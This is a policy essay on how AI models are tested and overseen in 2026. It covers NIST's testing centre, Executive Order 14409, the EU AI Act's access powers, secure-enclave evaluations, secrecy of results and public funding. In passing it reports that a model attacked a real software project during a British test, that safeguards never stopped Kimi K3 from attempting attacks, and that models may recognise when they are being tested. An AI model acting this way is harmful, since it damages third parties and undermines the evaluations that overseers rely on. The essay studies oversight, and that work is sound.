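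Critics also complain that industry dominates the committees. NIST describes the standards system as led by the private sector. A large company can pay an expert to attend committee meetings for years, while a small charity usually can't. Companies also have a clear interest in requirements that their products already meet.

NIST publishes early drafts partly in response to this, since anyone can comment on them by email without joining a committee. Civil rights and civil society organisations did so in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which praised AI 800-2 and proposed ways to strengthen and expand it. Committees also need to hear what developers know about their models. But commenting on a first draft doesn't give anyone a vote on the final version, and the committees can rewrite whatever NIST sends them. Using public money to help independent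 experts attend committee meetings would address the problem more directly than another comment period.

The last objection is that people will take a certificate as proof of safety. A Corporate Compliance Insights commentary on the TEVV-Athlon draft warns that a passing score can create "the wrong kind of confidence". A company could fully meet a documentation standard by accurately describing a dangerous model. Certificates also go out of date. One issued for GLM-5.2 would have misled anyone who used it to judge GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

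Defenders of certification can reply that it has the same limits in other industries. Buyers find a certificate for an electric kettle useful even though it doesn't guarantee that nobody will get scalded. An AI certificate could state the exact version, the permitted uses and an expiry date, and lapse when the developer changes the model. These terms would help, although busy buyers may look only at the logo.

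Singapore has chosen to approve the testers instead. On 18 May 2026 its government announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which recognises competent private testing companies and which AI Verify Foundation (2026) calls the first of its kind in Asia. Accreditation gives buyers a reason to trust that a laboratory knows how to run a test, without any official declaring a particular model safe. It doesn't determine who pays the laboratory or how much access the developer gives it to the model.

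## Access to models, independence and publication of results

Accreditation shows that a laboratory knows how to run a test, but the weight its results deserve also depends on how much access it had to the model, whom it answers to, and whether others can check its work.

Testers have access if they can examine a system closely enough to answer the question at hand. They are independent if they are not accountable to anyone with a stake in the result. The developer has a stake, and a government may too if it buys the model, promotes the industry or is in dispute with the company. Publication lets others check the method for mistakes and repeat the work.

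Few testers have good access to models, independence and the freedom to publish their results. A company's own safety team has excellent access but no independence. A university researcher with an ordinary customer account is independent and free to publish, but can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or a filter is blocking it. By the summer of 2026 the US testing centre was examining unreleased models, but its independence and freedom to publish were in doubt.

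### Access by agreement

The centre examines unreleased models with the developers' consent. In 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for government access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the agreements as the first of their kind. They did not provide for public reporting on the testing and did not include some leading developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

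On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI also signed agreements. The two older agreements continued on renegotiated terms, as a spokesperson confirmed to Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had published far fewer assessments.

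Developers often give the centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This access is the most valuable part of the arrangement, because evaluators otherwise could not see what a model can do when it refuses a request. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, where staff can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

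A company that voluntarily gives a government access to its model gets free testing by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons that its own staff may not legally know. Voluntary arrangements can produce better access than a law would, since few statutes would get a government an unfiltered model weeks before its launch. But a company can also decline, hand over an earlier version or leave too little time for testing, and the developer with the most to hide has the most reason to do so. A tester that needs the company's cooperation for its next model also has a motive to be lenient with the current one.

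Outsiders know little about the terms of the agreements. Later in May, the Department of Commerce removed, without explanation, a section of its website that described the three new ones, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that added a second route, through the security agencies. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a process with four steps:

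1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified benchmarks of how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
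4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the period of up to 30 days comes before release to the trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public launch, though journalists have often described it as a review before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that allowed only a weekend would still be within the terms. An earlier draft had a window of 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

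A month is long enough for automated tests. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. But a month is too short for an uplift study. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone growing a virus would not be a covered frontier model. The centre could still test it under the older agreements.

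NIST has only a consulting role in this process, through the Secretary of Commerce. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reported that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary process could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find a problem. It also warned that giving testers access would put sensitive details about many companies' models in one place on federal computers, making those computers an attractive target for attackers.

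### How voluntary is it?

Trump expressly ruled out reading the order as a licensing requirement, but events that summer made it less clear what "voluntary" meant. In June the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took both models off the market. It then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a few trusted partners whom officials approved one by one (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

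Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House has decided that its model threatens national security. If she is right, developers face much of the pressure of regulation without its usual protections, such as written criteria and a right of appeal.

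Gao reports that Trump's advisers told companies at a meeting on 4 August that the government would not start voluntary pre-release tests of open-weight models for now. The testing centre can still examine these models after their release, but if it gets a bad result then, nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model.

The companies disagree about what should replace the present arrangement. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and would let the government block a high-risk model. OpenAI wants Congress to set one national standard that overrides state laws. Google has proposed an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves and argue that open weights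 improve security and competition. Each company's position fits its business fairly well, so none is strong evidence of what would be best for the public.

### The European power to compel

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can require a company to give it access to a general-purpose model for evaluation. It can do this when the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the office's panel of independent scientists has raised an alert. The access can be through a programming interface or other technical means, and can include the source code. The office can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

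A company that refuses to give the European Commission access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge them by.

| | Can a developer refuse? | What the government can examine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agreements | Yes | Models from the companies that signed, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release |
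| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, on paper | Closed models that reach a secret threshold for hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| EU AI Act | Not without risking a fine | General-purpose models, including source code | Mainly once the model is on the EU market |

American testers get access to models earlier than European testers, but only the Europeans can compel companies to grant it. This power matters most when a company has something to hide, but it is less useful for stopping a dangerous release if the European office can use it only once the model is on sale. Using it also requires legal grounds and formal decisions, which take time.

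American states have also begun to require checks. Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, large developers will have to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Testing without handing over secrets

A developer may have a legitimate reason to refuse access. The weights of a leading model are worth a great deal of money, and a thief who copied them would have the model permanently. Testers also have information to protect. A government does not want to send a company its questions about nerve agents, and a hospital cannot hand over patients' records. Usually either the developer or the tester has to trust the other with confidential material.

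In March 2026 the centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study ways of evaluating AI while the data, the model or the benchmark stays confidential. OpenMined is a non-profit that writes open-source software for this purpose. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists trade secrets, data protection and national security among the possible reasons for confidentiality. The research is meant to inform voluntary standards, for example on measuring how much AI raises productivity at a workplace whose records are private.

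OpenMined had already tried the idea in a pilot with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used a secure enclave. This is a sealed area of a computer's hardware that protects the data inside it even from the machine's owner. The enclave also produces a signed record of the exact software it is running, and an outside service checks the signature. Both organisations can then confirm that the enclave will run only the program they agreed on.

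The test went like this:

1. UK AISI and Anthropic each kept their real material on their own servers and made an invented version with the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using only the invented versions.
3. Both organisations read the program and its rules, including who would receive the results, and approved it.
4. The real model and the real questions travelled to the enclave in encrypted form. The program ran, the researcher got the results, and the enclave shut down and erased what was left.

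The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Faster computers would therefore save little time, and Trask and colleagues want to find ways to shorten the approval.

The pilot was tiny. It used GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, instead of an Anthropic model, and five rows from a public biology dataset instead of secret questions. A leading model would need many chips working together, and the timing of the messages between them could leak information about it. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which no company would accept for a real product.

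Enclaves suit fixed tests better than red-teaming. Two organisations can inspect a program that asks 500 fixed questions and returns a score. A red team changes its approach after every answer, so the testers would have to see the model's replies, and the developer would have to approve an open-ended conversation in advance. An enclave can guarantee that the agreed program ran, but not that the program was a good test.

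### Whom the American testers answer to

As part of NIST, an agency with a long reputation for careful measurement, the US centre had distance from daily politics, but it lost much of that distance in 2026. It has never been independent of the government, because the President can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, who is in charge of NIST.

In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. According to Transformer, people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) had to correct a statement that Burns would leave the centre altogether. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (The Next Web, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head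 of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

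In a separate Associated Press report on 8 November, carried by ABC News, two former government officials said that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect staff still working at the centre, which had also lost other staff. These accounts agree on the direction of the change but leave its form uncertain. An informal reporting line is in some ways worse than a formal one, because outsiders cannot tell who gave an instruction.

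Critics worry that the White House might politicise judgements on anything from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The administration has a stake in the results because it has restricted one company's models, buys from several others and wants American firms to beat Chinese ones. A finding that an American model was dangerous, or that a model it had restricted was safe, could embarrass it.

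Others reply that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit. A small unit several levels down in a department can be objective and still have little or no effect if nobody with authority reads its results. In June 2026 the White House, not NIST, had the influence to hold up a release.

The British example suggests that the two aims are compatible. UK AISI is part of a ministry and is the government's main office for AI safety, yet it published a detailed report on its own failure when a model it was testing attacked a real software project. Distance from ministers seems to matter less than whether staff can publish unwelcome findings without losing their jobs. The American arrangement looks weak by that standard, because the centre lost two directors in one year and officials outside its department made it stop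 publishing reports.

Some safeguards would work regardless of whom the centre reports to. Examples include choosing benchmarks in advance, as the centre did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and giving the director a fixed term.

### One agency to write the test and judge by it

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps to design a classified benchmark, and its director then decides which models meet the threshold. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the agency both sets the standard and verifies compliance with it, and that no outside party with the right expertise can catch its errors.

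Such errors are common even among good testers. The US centre had been running one benchmark with internet access, and it discovered the error only because its staff could read other evaluators' published logs. An agency that designs a secret test and is the only one to run it has no comparable way to discover a mistake.

Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). Universities, non-profit bodies or companies run these research organisations, which have long-term relationships with the agencies that fund them. Twelve federal agencies sponsor 42 FFRDCs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Liu names four candidates: a national security centre at MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln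 Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon.

Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services under FedRAMP. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner". The order sets no such criteria, although trusted partners get early access to the most capable models.

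An extra assessor takes time and money. Liu considers this manageable because the four organisations already work under defence contracts and have the secure buildings and technical staff that the tests require. The government would therefore not have to build new laboratories, but the existing staff may not have time to spare, and all their work would have to fit into 30 days at most.

The proposal also has a weakness on its own terms, because the assessors would be independent of OpenAI and Google but not of the Department of Defense. The department would appoint them and already pays them, and the NSA, which wrote the benchmark, is part of it. A sponsor outside the department would solve this. An earlier paper from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, suggested a new FFRDC under the Department of Commerce, free of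 commercial interests. That laboratory would develop benchmarks and advance the evaluation of models, so it would need some internal division to avoid the problem that Liu describes.

Even an imperfect second assessor would be an improvement. Two teams working for the same department can still disagree about whether a task was broken, and officials could use that disagreement to judge how far to trust the result.

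### What stopped in June 2026

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Cairncross was one of the officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. The centre was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

The centre resumed publishing assessments of Chinese models and continued to issue guidance on methods, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" was too broad. On 17 July, less than six weeks after the news of the pause, the centre published a long assessment of GLM-5.2. Its joint results with UK AISI on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and the two bodies updated them on 12 August. In the autumn it issued guidance on incidents in testing and draft advice on uplift studies.

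The pause seems mainly to have deprived the public of reports on American models. There were already few of these, because the centre's assessments after 2024 had used American models mainly for comparison. But the five agreements of 2026 gave the centre early access to models from nearly every leading American developer, and the pause came just as the public might have begun to learn what the centre found.

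CAISI also dropped some details from its assessments of Chinese models. In 2025 it measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. The stated aims of its GLM-5.2 assessment (CAISI, 2026) cover the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, but not its political output. In *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the centre had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship.

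In the Kimi K3 results, a smaller omission is that the institutes gave several American scores only as averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", so readers can't tell how each model scored. The centre had named its American comparison models in the GLM-5.2 assessment six days earlier, so this may have been a choice about one document rather than a new policy.

### Questions from Congress

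Members of both parties objected. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote a letter asking that the centre be allowed to publish again. In the excerpt released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he argued that its research helps American developers of models and benchmarks. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House, not to the Secretary of Commerce, which suggests he thought the White House was in charge.

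In early August, five Democratic senators asked how the administration judges whether a model threatens national security. The Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) called the oversight unpredictable and the standards opaque. The senators also questioned the basis for the export controls on Anthropic and wanted Congress to write transparent federal rules. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) was addressed to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross. Gao reported the same week that the White House had put no single official in charge of AI oversight, which would explain why the letter had so many addressees.

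Khanna's letter to Lutnick on 13 August was the most specific. Khanna (2026) asked him to justify, by 1 September, three actions reported in the press: the removal of Burns and Fall, the deletion of the page about the testing agreements, and the block on model assessments. Khanna described Fall as having been removed, but officially Fall had resigned. Two months after the deadline, the Associated Press was still reporting the halt, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre.

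### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Three people told Axios that only companies involved in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

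Trump's order makes the benchmarking classified but does not require the framework to be either secret or public. The framework was expected to set out how the government would get access to a model, protect the company's confidential information, and guard against leaks by its own staff. Foreign governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn which companies take part, what criteria the government uses or how it reaches its conclusions. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that had not been at the meeting would have to decide whether to join the scheme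 without being able to read it.

### When secrecy is worth its cost

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, because developers could train on any that leaked. Some tasks may also contain working attacks. If a threshold is public, a company could adjust a model until it scored just below it.

Publishing results can also be dangerous. If a report shows that one unreleased model is much better than others at breaking into corporate networks, a spy agency could learn whose servers to attack to steal it. And companies may be less willing to give evaluators a version of a model without safeguards if they expect the results to become public.

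The benefit of keeping a test result secret depends on who could discover it anyway. UK AISI and the US centre published their finding that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Criminals could have discovered this in an afternoon, while a hospital's IT department probably would not have tried, so publication helped defenders more. Secrecy is more useful for an unreleased American model, because criminals cannot simply test it. But universities, rival institutes and journalists cannot test it either, so an error in the government's assessment could go uncorrected for much longer.

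The government could publish a description of its method while keeping the tasks and scores secret. Suppose the NSA's benchmark had 60 independent tasks and a model was covered if it completed at least half. A model with a true success rate of 45% would reach the threshold by luck about one time in four. With 600 tasks, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Publishing the number of tasks would let outsiders work this out and ask the agency to use more, without helping hackers.

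Another option is to publish each model's score on a test but keep the questions private, as the centre does with PortBench. Readers can then compare models, although they have to trust that the questions are sound.

An agency can also delay publishing a result. Security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw, give it time to fix it, and then publish. UK AISI's work on Anthropic's safeguards followed roughly this order, and the public learned about a class of attack after the company had dealt with it. Delay works well for a jailbreak, which a developer can fix, but less well for a capability such as hacking, because the model keeps the capability and the result may never become safe to publish. A fixed deadline would at least force someone to give a reason for keeping the result secret.

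For the most sensitive results, a second team with security clearance could repeat the test. The public would learn only whether the two teams agreed. Members of the congressional intelligence committees could read the full report, as they do with other secrets, though few could judge the statistics without help. An enclave like OpenMined's might eventually let an outside scientist run a check on secret data without seeing it.

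The agency could also prove that it had not changed the rules partway through, for example by moving the threshold to catch one company or spare another. Before testing a model, it would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing its tasks and threshold. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string, but changing even one character in the file produces a different string. An inspector could later check the file against the published fingerprint.

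The arguments for hiding test questions do not apply to the framework's procedures. The administration could classify the benchmark and still publish who may become a trusted partner, how long the government keeps a model and how to appeal against a decision. This would sacrifice very little security, because knowing these rules would not help anyone hack.

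## The case for public funding of evaluation research

A government can publish its testing rules at almost no cost, but finding out whether the tests are any good takes staff, computers and sometimes hundreds of volunteers. NAIAC thought the federal government should pay for this work. In the second finding of its May 2024 paper, it reported that evaluators had too little evidence behind their methods and that measuring AI's effects was still a young field.

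In its matching recommendation, the committee said agencies should use the methods they already have, such as impact assessments, red-teaming and real-world tests, without waiting for better ones. It also called for government funding, without naming an amount, for research on everything from technical audits to controlled tests with people. It wanted extra money for methods that examine a system's effects on society, because those were the rarest.

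NAIAC gave more concrete advice earlier, in its *Recommendation* (December 2023) on setting up the US AI Safety Institute. It asked for "hard funding", which usually means a stable budget instead of short-term grants. The money would pay for full-time researchers, computing and support staff, so that the institute could do original research and give grants to others. Members of the institute's consortium could contribute as volunteers, but the committee wanted the institute to lead the core research and did not want sensitive work to depend on volunteers alone. For comparison, it cited the National Center for Atmospheric Research's funding of about $100 million a year and Britain's "initial investment" of £100 million in its own institute.

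NAIAC never set out its case as a single argument, but the two papers together suggest one with five premises:

1. Officials and companies make decisions that the evidence on AI safety is too weak to support.
2. Better evaluation methods benefit everyone, so no single company will pay enough for them.
3. Developers have a stake in the results of tests on their own models.
4. A standards agency has the skill and neutrality to do the work.
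5. The cost is small compared with the benefit.

Someone could accept that the public should pay for this research and still doubt that NIST should get the money.

### How weak the evidence is

To show how little research there was, NAIAC cited a count published in April 2024 by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, in which safety made up 2% of the world's studies on AI. This figure is a share of papers, so it leaves out tests that companies run and never publish, and it doesn't measure spending. Safety research also includes much besides evaluation.

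The figure was more than two years old by December 2026, and the share could have risen or fallen since. Even an up-to-date share would be hard to interpret, because no one knows what the right share would be and because the share can fall while safety research grows. For example, if AI research as a whole tripled while safety research doubled, the share would fall from 2% to about 1.3%.

The poor quality of existing evaluations is better evidence for the premise. Few of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistics to compare models. Yet officials are making major decisions about individual models, such as imposing export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

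More money would not necessarily fix the problem. NAIAC itself reported that researchers had studied alignment (making a system's outputs match its designers' intentions) extensively and had still found it hard to measure. Money would clearly help with some gaps, such as when an uplift study needs several hundred people but has a budget for only 50. Other gaps need an idea that nobody has had yet, such as a reliable way to test a model that recognises tests. Public funding can pay more people to look for that idea, but the result is much less certain.

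### Why companies might pay too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can practically be kept from using it. Street lighting is an example. A published evaluation method fits the definition well, since any number of laboratories can use the same formula for a margin of error. So does free software such as Inspect, UK AISI's program for running evaluations, which anyone has been able to download since May 2024.

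Suppose, with invented figures, that a better test method would cost $5 million to develop. Ten AI companies would each gain $1 million from it, and the public would gain $3 million from fewer harmful failures. The total benefit would be $13 million, but no company will spend $5 million to gain $1 million. The ten could split the cost and pay $500,000 each, but each would gain more by letting the other nine pay, which economists call free-riding.

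In symbols, if C is the cost, b the gain to one company and h the gain to outsiders, a company pays for the method alone only if

b > C

while society benefits if

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + h > C

The difference between the two conditions is large when many companies would use the method, or when most of the harm it prevents would fall on people other than the developer's customers. Both situations are plausible for AI. For example, the maintainer whose software project Claude Mythos 5 attacked during a British test was not one of the developer's customers.

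However, the AI industry is unusual in having a few very large companies at the frontier. If one of the ten stood to gain $6 million, it would pay for the method itself and the other nine would get it free. Developers spend their own money on testing, partly because a public failure is expensive for them, and they publish some of their methods. They can also share costs through their association, the Frontier Model Forum. Companies will therefore produce some evaluation research without public money, but probably less than would be worthwhile, especially on harms to outsiders.

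Some of what evaluators produce isn't a public good. A set of secret test questions loses value if it leaks, so its owner must restrict access and can charge for it. A classified report helps only people with clearance. The argument for public funding is strongest for methods, software and results that the government publishes.

The free-rider problem is an argument for collective payment, but the money doesn't have to come from taxes. The Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies fees that help pay for reviewing their products. A similar levy on AI developers would spare taxpayers and prevent free-riding. But American testing is voluntary, and a company that could avoid the fee by declining a test would have another reason to decline. Congress would therefore have to charge every developer above a certain size, whether or not it took part in testing.

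### Nonprofit and commercial evaluators

Developers are poorly placed to be the final judges of their own models. DeepSeek's figures made its V4 Pro model look much closer to the leading American models than the US centre's tests did. Developers sometimes publish damaging findings, as Anthropic did about the attack during the British test, but outsiders can't tell how many such findings a company has withheld.

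This is a reason for having independent testers, but testers don't have to be part of a government to be independent of developers. Nonprofits have done important evaluation work. METR ran the randomised trial on software developers, and EleutherAI maintains a free program that many researchers use to run benchmarks. Nonprofits can hire at whatever salary their donors will support, and they don't have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. But they depend on those donors' interests, and on developers for access to unreleased models. Few can work with secret information about weapons. EleutherAI and FAR.AI, another nonprofit, have asked Congress to give NIST more money, which suggests that they don't see private work as a substitute for publicly funded work.

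Commercial evaluators are the other alternative. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with the US centre, is an example of what they can provide to a public tester. According to FedScoop, it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected them, and reviewers with the equivalent of a doctorate checked them. Older chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but Scale chose realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein.

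Scale ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. If the questions are independent, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so luck doesn't explain the gap. The scores alone don't measure how much the models help a novice, who may be able to find the same answers in any textbook.

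The researchers learned more from the models' refusals. They had expected models to refuse when a question looked risky and had little benefit, and to answer when the reverse was true, but they found no such relationship. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for the question. Developers could use that result to improve safeguards.

The government got this without building its own chemistry team. The two organisations worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and facilities but not pay its partner. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company asked which area of national security to begin with and that the government picked chemistry. He also said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

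Scale sells testing and evaluation services to companies and governments, and Fenkell said it could build similar tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. Meta, which also develops AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. This doesn't show that DualChem favours anybody, but a company in Scale's position has a commercial reason to produce tests that look useful to officials and don't alienate the developers it sells to. The centre would need its own chemists to notice a subtle bias.

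The work was also slow. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and published the first benchmark 20 months later. They may have worked on it for only part of that time, but leading models changed several times during those 20 months.

DualChem comes close to the limit NAIAC wanted to place on outside partners in sensitive work, since the government chose the subject and a Scale employee led the research. The centre could protect itself at fairly low cost by writing, say, 100 more questions that Scale never sees and checking whether models rank in the same order on both sets. It would need its own money and chemists to do this, so private work of this kind reduces the need for public funding but does not remove it.

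### Skill, pay and neutrality at NIST

NIST has over a century of experience in measurement, and its reports on statistical models and on cheating show that it can apply this experience to AI. However, it has difficulty hiring. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests 34 new posts for the testing centre. Most of the research and engineering posts would pay $143,913 a year, and the senior ones $169,279. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

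The 34 salaries total $4.9 million in a full year, so NIST could double them with less than a third of the $16 million increase it wants for the centre, if federal pay rules allowed it. Those rules may limit the centre more than its budget does, in which case a larger budget alone would mostly pay for more contracts and equipment.

Some members of Congress have noticed this. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, would put the centre into law and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he proposed removing the cap, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right number. A bipartisan Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on expanding the authority to hire such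 experts.

NAIAC also relied on NIST being "neutral", and called it part of an independent federal agency. The White House's growing influence over the centre has weakened that claim, and the wording of the budget request weakens it further. NIST justified the extra money partly as speeding up America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It would spend $5 million on research and published evaluations, while "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". A buyer in Brazil or India might reasonably wonder whether an agency with that aim would report that a Chinese model was the better product. But the centre has reported some results that favoured Chinese models, so the stated aim doesn't seem to have determined its measurements so far.

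Another policy in the same document could reduce the public benefit of NIST's grants. Under new government-wide rules, recipients may not use federal money to pay for publishing research results unless a statute specifically requires the publication or a federal agency approves it in advance. NIST says this will leave more money for research. But a university team with a NIST grant could have to find other money for a journal's publication fee or get approval first.

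### What Congress has provided

Congress can authorise more money for a programme than it appropriates. An authorisation permits an agency to run the programme and often states how much Congress may give it. An appropriation lets the agency spend the money. If Congress authorises $100 million but appropriates $10 million, the agency can spend only the $10 million.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that House and Senate negotiators told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. They set aside "up to" $10 million for the testing centre, with no minimum. They also rejected an administration proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary.

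For 2027 the administration wants to expand the centre while shrinking the agency that houses it. Spending on AI would rise from $56 million to $73 million, by NIST's count. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented at a June briefing, shows the centre's budget growing from $11 million to $28 million. The formal request puts the 2027 figure at $27 million, and the difference seems to come from how NIST treats inflation.

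Over the same year, NIST's laboratory programmes would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, about 14%. Biotechnology would lose roughly a third of its budget, and fundamental measurement research would lose about $50 million. Cybersecurity would lose much less. These cuts may leave the centre, which tests models for biological and cyber risks, with fewer specialists to consult elsewhere in NIST.

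NIST's total budget would drop from $1.85 billion in 2026 to $854 million. Most of that drop comes from the end of $663 million in funding for local projects that members of Congress had requested for 2026 only.

| Measure | What it provides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | At least $55 million for AI at NIST, up to $10 million of it for the centre | Law; a stopgap continues it until 11 December |
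| Administration's 2027 request | $73 million for AI, of which $27–28 million for the centre; $729.2 million for laboratory programmes | Proposal |
| House 2027 appropriations bill | $725.4 million for laboratory programmes | Approved in committee |
| Senate 2027 appropriations bill | $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole | Committee's bill |
| Obernolte's bill | Permission to give the centre $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee; provides no money itself |

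The House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration asked for.

The Senate's version came in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $1.1 billion for NIST, well above the administration's request. The accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports research on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and weather at NIST and two other science agencies, but its summary does not specify an amount for AI.

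Obernolte's bill passed the House science committee unanimously on 25 June. He called its $20 million a year "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but didn't want a dispute over money to endanger the bill.

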